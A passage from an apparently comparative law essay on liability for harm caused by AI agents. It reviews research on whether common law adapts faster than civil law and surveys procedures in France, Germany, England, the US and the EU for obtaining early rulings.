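| Client against the careful firm | Wins if promised a result (settled); otherwise probably loses (guess) | As in England | As in England | Wins if section 278 covers software (guess) |
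| Nadia against the careless firm | Small sum under data protection law (guess) | Wins if files are property (guess) | Wins (settled) | Small sum under the GDPR (guess) |
| Nadia against the careful firm | Loses (guess) | Loses (guess) | Wins if the client was promised a result (settled) or custody covers software (guess) | Loses (guess) |
| Client against the developer | Loses (guess) | Loses (guess) | Wins if the developer broke its contract with the firm (settled) | Loses (guess) |
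| Nadia against the developer | Loses (guess) | Wins if files are property and the agent is a defective product (guess) | Wins if the agent is defective and newly marketed (guess) | The same, but for little money (guess) |

The table assumes that the firm's contract does not limit its liability, but most such contracts do. Suppose the firm's standard terms cap its liability at one year's fees, €20,000. Californian courts usually enforce such caps between businesses. An English court would enforce the cap only if it was reasonable. A French court would disregard it if it deprived the firm's main promise of its substance, or if the firm's fault was gross. German courts rarely accept a standard term that caps liability for a central duty below the foreseeable loss, even between businesses. The client might recover €20,000 in California and €200,000 in Germany for the same careless deletion.

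## Does research show that precedent adapts faster than codes?

The law on AI agents still has many gaps, as the case of the deleted archive showed. Since the 1970s, some economists and lawyers have argued that common law systems fill such gaps better than civil law systems, because judges can correct a rule one case at a time, while only the legislature can amend a code. If they are right, England and California should develop good rules on AI agents before France and Germany.

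### Why bad rules might die out

Richard Posner, an American law professor who later became a federal appeals judge, suggested in 1973 that judge-made law tends towards efficient rules. A liability rule is efficient if it leads people to take the precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent, and no others. Posner thought appeals judges had career or other personal reasons to look for such rules.

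In 1977 Paul Rubin and George Priest separately argued that the law could improve even if judges did not care about efficiency. For example, a confirmation prompt costing €10 a year might stop an AI agent from deleting €100 worth of a client's files a year. If the law does not hold the storage firm liable, the client loses €100 every year and has that much to gain from a new rule. If the law makes the firm pay, the firm installs the prompt and has only €10 a year to gain from a new rule. People should therefore challenge the inefficient rule more often, until a judge replaces it, and leave the efficient one alone.

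The argument depends on who goes to court. A client that loses one archive gains little from a better rule for future clients, whereas a company that faces hundreds of similar claims has good reason to fight for a rule that suits it, even if that rule is inefficient. *The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2006) lists several sceptics, including Gillian Hadfield, who replied to Rubin and Priest in 1992 that litigants do not necessarily challenge less efficient precedents more often.

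The idea gained a much larger following in the late 1990s. The economists Rafael La Porta, Florencio López-de-Silanes, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny sorted countries by the origin of their commercial law and reported that those with English-derived law protected investors better than those with French-derived law. This became known as legal origins theory. Armour, Deakin and colleagues note in *How Do Legal Rules Evolve?* (2009) that the World Bank uses this research to assess and promote legal reforms.

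The theory's supporters offered two explanations. Common law judges may be more independent of the government and so better at protecting private property from it. Or common law may keep up better with a changing economy, which is the explanation that would matter for AI.

### Adaptability in 115 countries

Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine (2002), in *Law and Finance*, tested the two explanations against each other. Their data covered up to 115 countries, of which 43 had company law derived from English law, 61 from French, six from German and five from Scandinavian. Missing information cut the sample to 54 in some calculations.

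The researchers measured adaptability by whether a country counts judicial decisions as a source of law and by how far its judges must base rulings on statutes rather than general fairness. Data for the second measure came from law firms, which described how their courts would handle evicting a tenant for unpaid rent and collecting a bounced cheque. They measured judicial independence by how long top judges stay in office and whether those judges can hear cases against the government.

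Countries that scored higher on adaptability had more lending, larger stock markets and better protection of property. Judicial independence did not have the effect the theory predicted in any of the twelve calculations that included both factors. Even the smallest estimates for adaptability were very large, with lending to private borrowers 130 percentage points of GDP higher and the stock market 52 points larger where judicial decisions counted as a source of law.

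The lending figure is too large to take literally. At the time, private lending exceeded 140 per cent of GDP in the United States and in three countries with civil codes, the Netherlands, Japan and Switzerland. It was below 5 per cent in countries such as Sudan and Sierra Leone. A gain of 130 points would take a country nearly from the lowest level in the world to the highest.

Beck and colleagues distinguished legal systems by how easily they adapt, not by whether they rest on codes or precedents. They relied on comparative lawyers who argue that the French revolutionaries tried to stop judges from making law, and that French judges soon found ways around this. France's colonies received the official doctrine without the workarounds. The drafters of the German code, by contrast, accepted from the start that judges would develop it. The theory therefore predicts rigid law in many countries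 that adopted the French code, but not necessarily in France, and predicts that German law will be nearly as adaptable as English law.

The results partly fit this. Countries with German-derived law had more developed finance than those with French-derived law in five of six calculations, and in three of the six they also had more developed finance than those with English-derived law. But only six countries had German-derived law. Every result held when the analysis was repeated without the eleven countries where the legal traditions took shape, including England, the United States, France and Germany. The finding thus rests on countries that received their law from elsewhere, and it gives little reason to expect English judges to adapt faster than French or German ones.

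Their historical examples are also mixed. German and English courts came to let a creditor transfer a debt just by agreeing with the new creditor, while French law did not treat the transfer as complete until the debtor had been notified. But English judges insisted that only a party to a contract could sue on it, even if the contract benefited an outsider. Parliament did not relax this rule until 1999, long after continental legislatures had given outsiders the right to sue.

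In a later study, *Law and Firms' Access to Finance* (2004), Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine used a survey of more than 4,000 firms in 38 countries and again found that adaptability mattered more than judicial independence. Firms rated their difficulty in raising money from 1 (no obstacle) to 4 (major obstacle). The researchers concede that both studies have a basic weakness, because adaptability concerns change over time and they had only a snapshot of each legal system. Whether a country officially counts judgments as a source of law is a poor guide to how quickly its judges respond to something new. French judges, for example, built strict liability for things out of one phrase in the code without any official power to make rules.

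### A dog, a leash and two judges

Gennaioli and Shleifer asked what would happen if judges were biased and often preferred to avoid the effort of changing the law. They worked this out using a simple dispute in which an unleashed dog bites somebody and the court must decide whether the owner is liable.

In their model, an owner should use a leash if the dog's aggressiveness and the crowdedness of the place, each rated from 0 to 1, add up to at least 1. The first case to reach an appeal court is only about the dog's aggressiveness, so the judge sets a cut-off for that, say 0.5, and only owners of dogs above it are liable. This rule gives the wrong answer in a quarter of all possible cases. For example, it excuses the owner of a fairly gentle dog (0.3) in a busy playground (0.8), although the numbers add up to 1.1.

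A later judge has to respect that precedent but can distinguish it because the earlier court did not consider the location. If too much caution and too little are equally harmful to society, the best refinement holds owners of gentle dogs liable where crowding is above 0.75 and excuses owners of aggressive dogs where it is below 0.25. The playground case is then decided correctly, and the share of wrong decisions falls from a quarter to an eighth.

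The same technique lets a judge undo a precedent while claiming to follow it. If the first judge had made every owner liable, a second judge who sympathised with owners could confine liability to the most crowded place imaginable, effectively abolishing it. Gennaioli and Shleifer conclude that the law reaches the best available rule only if every judge is unbiased, changing the law takes judges little effort, and too much caution does as much harm as too little.

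Gennaioli and Shleifer's more optimistic result is that if judges readily distinguish precedents, the law improves on average even when many judges are strongly biased. Biases in opposite directions cancel out over many possible sequences of cases, leaving a rule that takes more of the relevant facts into account. They named this result after Judge Cardozo, who wrote in 1921 that "the eccentricities of judges balance one another". Overruling has no such benefit. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Evolution of Precedent*, the rules generally became volatile when judges could discard precedents outright.

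In this model, the law settles once judges have considered the only two facts that matter. Assuming that only two facts matter is reasonable for dogs, but with AI agents new facts keep becoming relevant, such as whether an agent asks before it deletes something or can launch other agents. Distinguishing earlier cases would help judges take account of each new fact, but the law might never settle.

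### Thirty-five years of leaking windows

Posner later helped to test his hypothesis with Shleifer, one of the founders of legal origins theory. *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, 2010) covers 461 decisions by American state appeal courts from 1970 to 2005 on the economic loss rule in construction disputes. This rule bars negligence claims for pure economic loss. If a builder fits windows so badly that they let in the rain, the owner cannot sue in negligence for the cost of refitting them, but may have a claim under the contract. If the rain ruins the furniture, the owner can sue in negligence for that damage.

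Most courts accept a few exceptions, such as fraud and damage to other property. Some courts have added exceptions that most others reject, such as one for owners who have no contract to sue on. Posner's hypothesis implies that these unusual exceptions should gradually disappear. For about twenty-five years they did become rarer, until courts used them in only about 10 per cent of cases. Then, from the mid-1990s, they became more common again. The paper notes that if it had been written ten years earlier, it would have reported that the law had converged.

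The states did not converge on a common rule either. Courts in Colorado held that builders owe homeowners a duty in negligence, while courts in neighbouring Utah held that they do not. Niblett and colleagues could not explain such differences by region, economic growth, the way states choose judges or the judges' politics. Sympathy for weak parties may have played some part. Courts used an unusual exception in 18 per cent of cases in which a weak party, such as a homeowner, sued a strong one, such as a manufacturer, compared with 7 per cent of cases between two strong parties. But the rate was also 18 per cent in the small group of cases in which a strong party sued a weak one.

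Courts still applied the rule with its standard exceptions in about 88 per cent of cases, and the law within a single state may have been quite settled, so these results do not mean that the law was chaotic. The rule also lies on the disputed border between contract and negligence, where judges had more room to disagree than usual. The study included no civil law country for comparison, and German courts might have done no better with the same disputes.

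### Five countries, year by year

Armour and colleagues tried to remedy the lack of data over time that Beck and colleagues had acknowledged. They scored the legal protection of shareholders, creditors and workers in Britain, the United States, India, France and Germany from 1970 to 2005. If common law adapted faster, protection in the three common law countries should have changed at a different pace than in France and Germany.

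Research on five countries found no significant difference between the civil law and common law families in how the law changed. Shareholder protection, the subject on which legal origins theory began, rose substantially in the civil law countries. The five countries' laws diverged until the late 1980s and then converged somewhat, especially on shareholder protection. Labour law fitted the theory best, although countries within the same family used quite different methods.

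The scores cover only five countries, and in all of them much of the law on companies, insolvency and employment comes from statutes. The scores therefore measure how legislatures kept up at least as much as how judges did. But this is a problem for a theory that credits common law countries with flexible judges. English judges deciding company cases work within a long and detailed Act, and one lawyer whom Armour and colleagues quote thinks that continental judges, who interpret broader principles, have more freedom. Mathias Siems, a co-author, had earlier listed 35 things that make a legal system adaptable. Only seven concern judicial decisions, and the others include quick legislation, lawyers' fees and openness to foreign ideas.

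The histories of companies and cars are consistent with this, since legislatures made many of the main rules in both families.

*Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) also casts doubt on the supposed difference. In this experiment, 299 judges from seven countries, including France, Germany, India and the United States, had up to 55 minutes to decide an appeal in an international criminal case. Each judge received one of several precedents at random, and a computer recorded which documents they opened. Document use and written reasons differed between countries, but not between common law and civil law, and the precedents had barely any detectable effect. However, the precedents came from a court of the same rank, so the experiment did not test the strongest kind, binding rulings from a higher court.

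### Two models with opposite advice

Economists who compare case law and statutes in theoretical models disagree about which is better for a changing world. *Case Law versus Statute Law* (Ponzetto and Fernandez, 2008) models appeal judges who disagree with one another but are partly bound by precedent. Their rulings gradually converge on efficient and predictable rules, while statutes do not. In the model, case law is therefore best if the right rule stays the same over time. If society changes, the best system uses both, and the paper predicts that common law and civil law will become more alike.

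*Statute law or case law?* (2008), an article from the London School of Economics, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It recommends case law for fields that change often, such as finance, and statutes for slow-changing ones, such as inheritance. The difference comes largely from the assumptions. In this model, judges under a statute have no discretion, so the law cannot respond to anything new. The article calls this assumption extreme. It does not describe a French judge applying the general clause on fault, or a German judge extending an article by analogy.

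Because AI changes quickly, the London model implies that the law on it should be left to judges, while Ponzetto and Fernandez favour a combination of judges and legislation. Ponzetto and Fernandez's assumptions are closer to how the four countries work. California, for example, relies on precedent for most negligence claims but passed a statute removing the defence that an AI acted autonomously.

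### Colonies and coding errors

Few countries chose their legal family, which is a further problem for legal origins theory, but Beck and colleagues tried to make use of it. A country might have busier courts and more case law because it is rich, rather than being rich because of its courts and case law. To avoid confusing the two, they used only the differences in adaptability that a country's legal family could predict, since lending in the 1990s cannot have caused a conquest in the nineteenth century.

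The method works only if the colonisers' law affected finance through the courts and not through anything else the colonisers did. *Legal Origin or Colonial History?* (Klerman, Mahoney and colleagues, 2011) reports that, in countries that received their legal system from outside, legal family is almost perfectly correlated with the European powers' colonial policies. This makes it very hard to separate the effects of English precedents from those of British rule. Britain's colonies also seem to have been richer than France's when colonisation began, according to the review of the debate in *Do Legal Origins Predict Legal Substance?* (Bradford, Chang and colleagues, 2020).

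Another reason for suspicion is that researchers have linked legal origin to very different outcomes. Bradford and colleagues list economic growth, military conscription and HIV transmission among them. Flexible judges are unlikely to have caused all three, but colonial history could plausibly have affected each.

The disadvantage of French law may also be smaller than the early studies suggested. *State History, Legal Adaptability and Financial Development* (2018) finds that French legal origin mostly has no effect on finance, or at most a weak negative one. Countries with German and Scandinavian law started behind those with English law but caught up as their history as states grew longer.

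Finally, the original data contained mistakes. When Holger Spamann, a Harvard law professor, corrected La Porta and his co-authors' scores for investor protection in each country, common law countries no longer scored higher. This undermines the claim that legal family determines the content of investor law. Beck and colleagues compared legal families with the size of markets and did not use those scores, so the correction does not directly refute their work.

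### From stock markets to AI agents

None of these studies measured how long a legal system takes to reach a binding rule after the first dispute over a new technology. Most of the international evidence is about finance, where people usually deal with each other by agreement. A bank and a borrower can often use their contract to avoid an unhelpful rule, so they mainly need courts that enforce what they agreed. Nadia, whose photographs the storage firm's agent deleted, had no contract with anyone, so a country could have excellent law for lenders and still leave her without a claim.

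In an experiment on a car accident case, Klerman and Spamann (2022, *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*) gave 61 American federal judges 50 minutes to reach a decision and varied the applicable law at random. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the outcome, or that a precise rule constrained judges more than a vague standard. If that held in real courts, whether a statute or a precedent governs an AI accident would matter less than lawyers suppose. But the sample was small, and judges in an experiment do not have to worry about appeals.

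The comparison by Bradford and colleagues is more useful for AI because it separates an old field of law from a new one. They described the property law of 91 countries by 170 yes-or-no features and competition law by 91 features, then compared every pair of countries. Pairs from the same legal family had clearly more similar property law than other pairs, with an average correlation of 0.34 against 0.27. In competition law the average was 0.43 for both groups. Most countries adopted competition law only after 1990, and they tended to copy the European Union or the United States whatever their own legal family.

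New statutes on AI may spread in the same way, so a country's legal family could be a poor guide to what they contain. Claims for damages are different because they still depend mostly on old rules about fault, contracts and custody of things, which is why Nadia's prospects varied between England, California, France and Germany. The study measured how similar the laws were, not how quickly countries adopted them.

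Of these subjects, the economic loss rule is the closest to the disputes that AI agents cause. Those disputes are mostly about lost money, and a storage firm and its client can divide the risk by contract, as a builder and a homeowner can. Construction changed little between 1970 and 2005, yet American courts still could not agree on the rule. They are less likely to agree about a technology that changes every few months. More lawsuits might help, since courts in states with many construction cases made fewer unusual exceptions. But even among the busiest states, California's courts allowed some exception to the rule in 53 per cent of their cases, and New York's in 16 per cent.

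## What delays a settled rule in each system?

A court can make a binding rule only when somebody has lost enough to sue, refuses to settle and appeals. Few claims over harm by AI agents have reached an appeal court, whereas American appeal courts had hundreds of construction disputes in which to work out the economic loss rule. Legislatures can act without a lawsuit, but an election can end a bill before it passes, and EU member states often miss the deadline for writing a directive into national law. Both kinds of delay occur in civil law and common law countries.

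### Why few disputes reach a top court

The main French civil courts received about 1.3 million new claims on the merits in 2025, not counting divorces (Ministère de la Justice, *Les tribunaux judiciaires*, 2026). Only about 13 per cent of their cases went to appeal in 2024, and appeal courts took 13.5 months on average in 2025 (Ministère de la Justice, 2026). The Cour de cassation received 13,500 new cases in 2024 (Ministère de la Justice, *La Cour de cassation*, 2025).

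Small claims can reach a top court if the procedure is cheap. The man who booked a seat for "noch unbekannt" ("not yet known") recovered only €182.71, but his case went to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. German lawyers' fees normally follow a scale based on the sum in dispute, and judges can allow an appeal over any amount. Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada was worth a few hundred dollars and ended in a tribunal whose decisions set no binding precedent. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers even if it wins, so if an AI agent deleted someone's family photographs, that person would probably spend more on a lawyer than a court would award.

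Some litigants want a court to decide the legal question. Stephen Thaler's persistence is the main reason so many countries have decided whether an AI can be an inventor. Companies that expect many similar claims usually want to avoid a ruling, and they can often do so by paying the claimant.

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed "in principle" to settle several lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and self-harm, according to Nolan (2026), *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. The cases came from Florida, New York, Colorado and Texas, and Axios' *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) called the settlements the first resolutions in this wave of litigation. The Florida court dismissed Megan Garcia's lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and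 Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

A settlement like this can be the right choice for a bereaved family, which avoids years of litigation about a child's death. But later claimants still have no binding ruling to rely on, and nobody negotiating the settlement has to consider them. The theory that inefficient rules attract more lawsuits until a judge replaces them depends on enough of those lawsuits ending in a judgment.

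Arbitration clauses can keep a dispute out of court. The parties agree by contract to let a private arbitrator decide, usually confidentially, and the award creates no precedent. American courts generally enforce these clauses against consumers. In September 2025 a mother told a US Senate committee that Character.AI had forced her family's claim into arbitration because of terms her son had supposedly accepted at 15.

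European consumers have more protection against arbitration clauses. In France they can ignore such a clause, in Germany it binds them only if they signed it in a separate document, and in England it does not bind them for claims of up to £5,000. Between businesses, all four countries enforce these clauses. If an AI agent ruins a company's database and the supplier's contract requires arbitration, the public may never learn who paid. Nadia could still go to court because she had no contract with the storage firm.

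### Rules that apply to the past

A statute normally applies only to what happens after it takes effect. Article 2 of the French Civil Code states this as a general principle, and American courts presume that Congress did not intend a statute to apply retroactively. A judge's ruling normally applies to earlier events as well, because the court treats it as what the law required all along.

In 2001, the Cour de cassation applied a later rule to a birth 27 years earlier. A doctor had not warned a pregnant patient about a rare risk of a breech birth, and the child was born with an injured arm. French courts did not require doctors to mention exceptional risks in 1974, but the court held the doctor to the stricter duty it had developed since, reasoning that nobody has a right to unchanging case law.

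When judges change a rule, they occasionally protect people who relied on the old one. In 2003 Germany's Federal Court of Justice made new members of a partnership liable for its existing debts, but spared those who had already joined. In 2005 the House of Lords accepted that it might one day limit a ruling's effect to the future, but declined to do so in that case.

Suppose an AI agent deletes a French client's files in 2027, and in 2031 the Cour de cassation decides that software is a thing in its user's custody. Other people who lost files in 2027 can rely on that ruling if they sue in time, which in France usually means within five years of learning of the loss. Even a careful deployer has to pay under a rule that no court had announced in 2027, and it may have no insurance for it. If parliament enacts the same rule in 2031 instead, it does not apply to the 2027 losses.

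A late court ruling can still help the first victims because it can apply to past harm, while a late statute usually leaves them out. The EU's new product liability rules, for example, do not cover products put on the market before the rules apply. Deployers can fairly complain that retroactive rulings are unpredictable, but the prospect of one also gives them a reason to be careful before any court has ruled. Legislatures can also make laws retroactive. France's Badinter law of 1985 applied to pending lawsuits and to accidents in the three years before its publication.

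### Getting an early answer in Germany

Until 2024, a company facing thousands of similar claims in Germany could prevent a judgment by paying off the one claimant whose case had reached the Federal Court of Justice. Under a new procedure, the *Leitentscheidungsverfahren* (lead-decision procedure), the court can designate a pending appeal that raises questions important to many other cases and answer those questions even if the parties settle or withdraw.

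The Bundesgerichtshof chose its first case for a leading decision on 31 October 2024, the day the law took effect (order published as *Leitentscheidungsverfahren zu Ansprüchen aufgrund eines Scraping-Vorfalls bei Facebook*, 2024). In 2018 and 2019, strangers had entered random phone numbers into Facebook's contact-finding tool and matched them to user profiles. The data of about 533 million users appeared online in April 2021. A court in Bonn awarded one user €250, but the appeal court in Cologne awarded him nothing. Another 25 appeals over the leak were pending at the Bundesgerichtshof, and several thousand cases were pending in lower courts.

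Nobody settled, so the court gave an ordinary judgment on 18 November 2024. It is unknown whether the designation discouraged a settlement (Voit 2025, *Das Leitentscheidungsverfahren*). The court held that losing control of personal data is itself a harm that a court can compensate, and considered about €100 appropriate, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024). When the court ruled, many victims had about six weeks left to sue, because the German limitation period generally ends three years after the year in which the victim learns of the harm.

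Lead decisions do not bind other courts, and Voit doubts that they will reduce the number of lawsuits much. After the Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that banks had charged certain account fees unlawfully, banks still refused refunds, and the court had to rule again in 2024. Lawmakers, however, expected about 25 lead decisions a year, each helping to finish some 2,000 first-instance cases, according to the law firm SZA (2024). Under the text in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 20/13025*, lower courts can pause similar cases while a lead decision is pending, unless a party shows weighty reasons against it.

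The procedure would suit a faulty update that made one company's agents delete thousands of customers' files, but not the storage firm's mistake, which harmed only two people. The procedure also starts late, because a case must first get through the lower courts. Trial judges cannot refer a question themselves. Voit defends this restriction because it lets the top court choose the right moment and case.

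### Questions for Paris and Luxembourg

French trial and appeal judges can ask the Cour de cassation for an opinion in the middle of a case. Under French Business Law's *Article 1031-1*, the judge must notify the parties and invite their comments, then pauses the case until the opinion arrives. The top court has three months to reply, according to the Sénat's report on the bill that created the procedure. The Cour de cassation's *Avis n° 1300005 du 21 janvier 2013* (2013) answered a question from the appeal court in Poitiers nine weeks after the court received it.

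Whether software is a "thing" that someone can have in their custody would suit this procedure, because the question is new and hard and a judge can answer it without deciding who was careless. But the question must also arise in many disputes, which keeps the caseload down. The textbook *L'essentiel de l'organisation juridictionnelle* puts the number of opinions at about ten a year. The condition also means that judges generally cannot ask until the harm has become common. An opinion binds nobody, not even the judge who asked for it, though lower courts have good reason to follow it. A commission on the future of the Cour de cassation has proposed making the procedure easier to use.

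Any court in an EU member state can ask the Court of Justice in Luxembourg what EU law means, and a top court generally must if the answer is unclear. According to Gaudissart's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*, these requests, called references, took 16.9 months on average in 2025. Parties or judges asked for a faster procedure in 88 cases, and the Court of Justice used such a procedure in only seven. German courts sent 61 references that year and French courts sent 17.

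A case about AI has already reached the Court of Justice in this way. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news websites, sued Google because its Gemini chatbot allegedly used the company's articles in answers and in training. A court near Budapest referred four questions on 3 April 2025, and the Court of Justice heard arguments on 10 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges but does not bind them, gave an opinion on 3 November 2026. By then the reference had been pending for 19 months, longer than the average one takes to finish.

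Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the judges to reject the two questions about training as hypothetical, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He discussed them anyway but called some of his views provisional. If the judges agree, claimants in other AI cases who cannot find out how a developer built or trained its system may also be unable to put a question about it to the court. The disclosure orders that the new product liability rules allow should help such claimants.

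### Shortcuts in England and America

English claimants can sometimes take a "leapfrog" appeal from the High Court straight to the Supreme Court. The trial judge must certify the case and the Supreme Court must agree to hear it, but since 2015 the other side has not been able to veto the appeal. One ground is that a Court of Appeal precedent binds the High Court judge. A claimant whose valuable files were deleted could use this ground, because the Court of Appeal's 2014 ruling that nobody can possess a database is an obstacle to the claim.

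A test case can be faster still if somebody is willing to bring one. When insurers refused to pay businesses that had closed during the pandemic, the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, sued eight insurers on policyholders' behalf in June 2020. It used a court scheme for financial questions of general importance. The appeal went straight to the Supreme Court, which ruled in January 2021, seven months after the case began. The regulator could perhaps bring a similar case over AI agents that trade or give financial advice. No British regulator has a comparable role for AI agents in general, which leaves the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's non-binding statements as the alternative.

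In the United States, a federal court applying unsettled state law can often send, or "certify", the question to the state's supreme court. In Florida, only the US Supreme Court and the federal appeals courts can do this, so the trial judge in Garcia's case could not have asked the Florida Supreme Court whether a chatbot app is a product. The Eleventh Circuit could ask that court about Tesla's liability in the *Benavides* appeal. The Ninth Circuit could have asked the California Supreme Court about the state's computer crime statute in Amazon's case against Perplexity, but it interpreted the statute itself.

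Certification can take years. In December 2021 the Ninth Circuit asked the California Supreme Court how the economic loss rule applied to a lawyer's claim that Uber had concealed important facts. The California court answered in August 2024.

| Procedure | Who starts it | Who must follow the answer | Use in AI cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| German lead decision | Federal Court of Justice, in a pending appeal | Nobody, formally | None known |
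| French opinion | Trial or appeal judge | Nobody, formally | None known |
| Reference to the EU Court of Justice | Any court in a member state | All courts in the EU | Like Company, on copyright |
| English leapfrog appeal | A party, with both courts' agreement | All lower courts in England | None known |
| American certified question | A federal court, depending on the state | That state's courts, and federal courts applying its law | None known |

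Of the five procedures, only the French opinion and the EU reference let any trial judge in the country put a question of law to another court before deciding the case. Both come from systems in which civil law predominates. But the French opinion is not binding, and the EU court can rule only on EU law, so it cannot decide whether section 278 of the German Civil Code covers software.

### When legislatures run out of time

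In Britain, Germany and the United States, unfinished bills lapse when the legislature's term ends. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law only two days before the prime minister called an election in May 2024. A data protection bill that had been in Parliament since March 2023 did not pass in time, and its successor became law only in June 2025. Germany's bill on company sanctions lapsed in 2021. In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025 to apply product liability to AI systems, will have to be reintroduced unless it passes before the next Congress meets in January 2027.

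Industry lobbying can also stop a bill, though its effect is hard to separate from other causes. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have let the state sue developers of the largest AI models over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it covered models based on their size rather than the risk of their use. Less than a year later, the legislature passed the much narrower ban on blaming an AI's autonomy.

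Member states must transpose EU directives into national law, which adds a stage. The European Commission reported that in December 2025 they had yet to do so for an average of 1.1 per cent of single market directives. New directives are usually late, and the share was 61.9 per cent for the seven whose deadlines had fallen in the previous three months. Across all overdue directives, the average delay was 9.7 months.

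On 25 September 2026 the Commission opened proceedings against 26 countries over gas market rules and against all 27 over industrial pollution, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). The first, out-of-court stage of such proceedings lasted 15.2 months on average in 2025. If France passed its law on defective products after the average delay of 9.7 months, counted from the deadline of 9 December 2026, the law would arrive in late September 2027. This date is rough, because the average delay covers directives that some countries had still not finished writing into national law.

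The EU can also change its plans before or after a law passes. The Commission withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive, and the omnibus postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

Legal family is still a poor predictor of how promptly a country transposes directives, as it was for the 1985 directive. Ireland, a common law country, and Sweden, which is not, had the fewest open cases for late transposition in December 2025, with 12 each against an average of 21.
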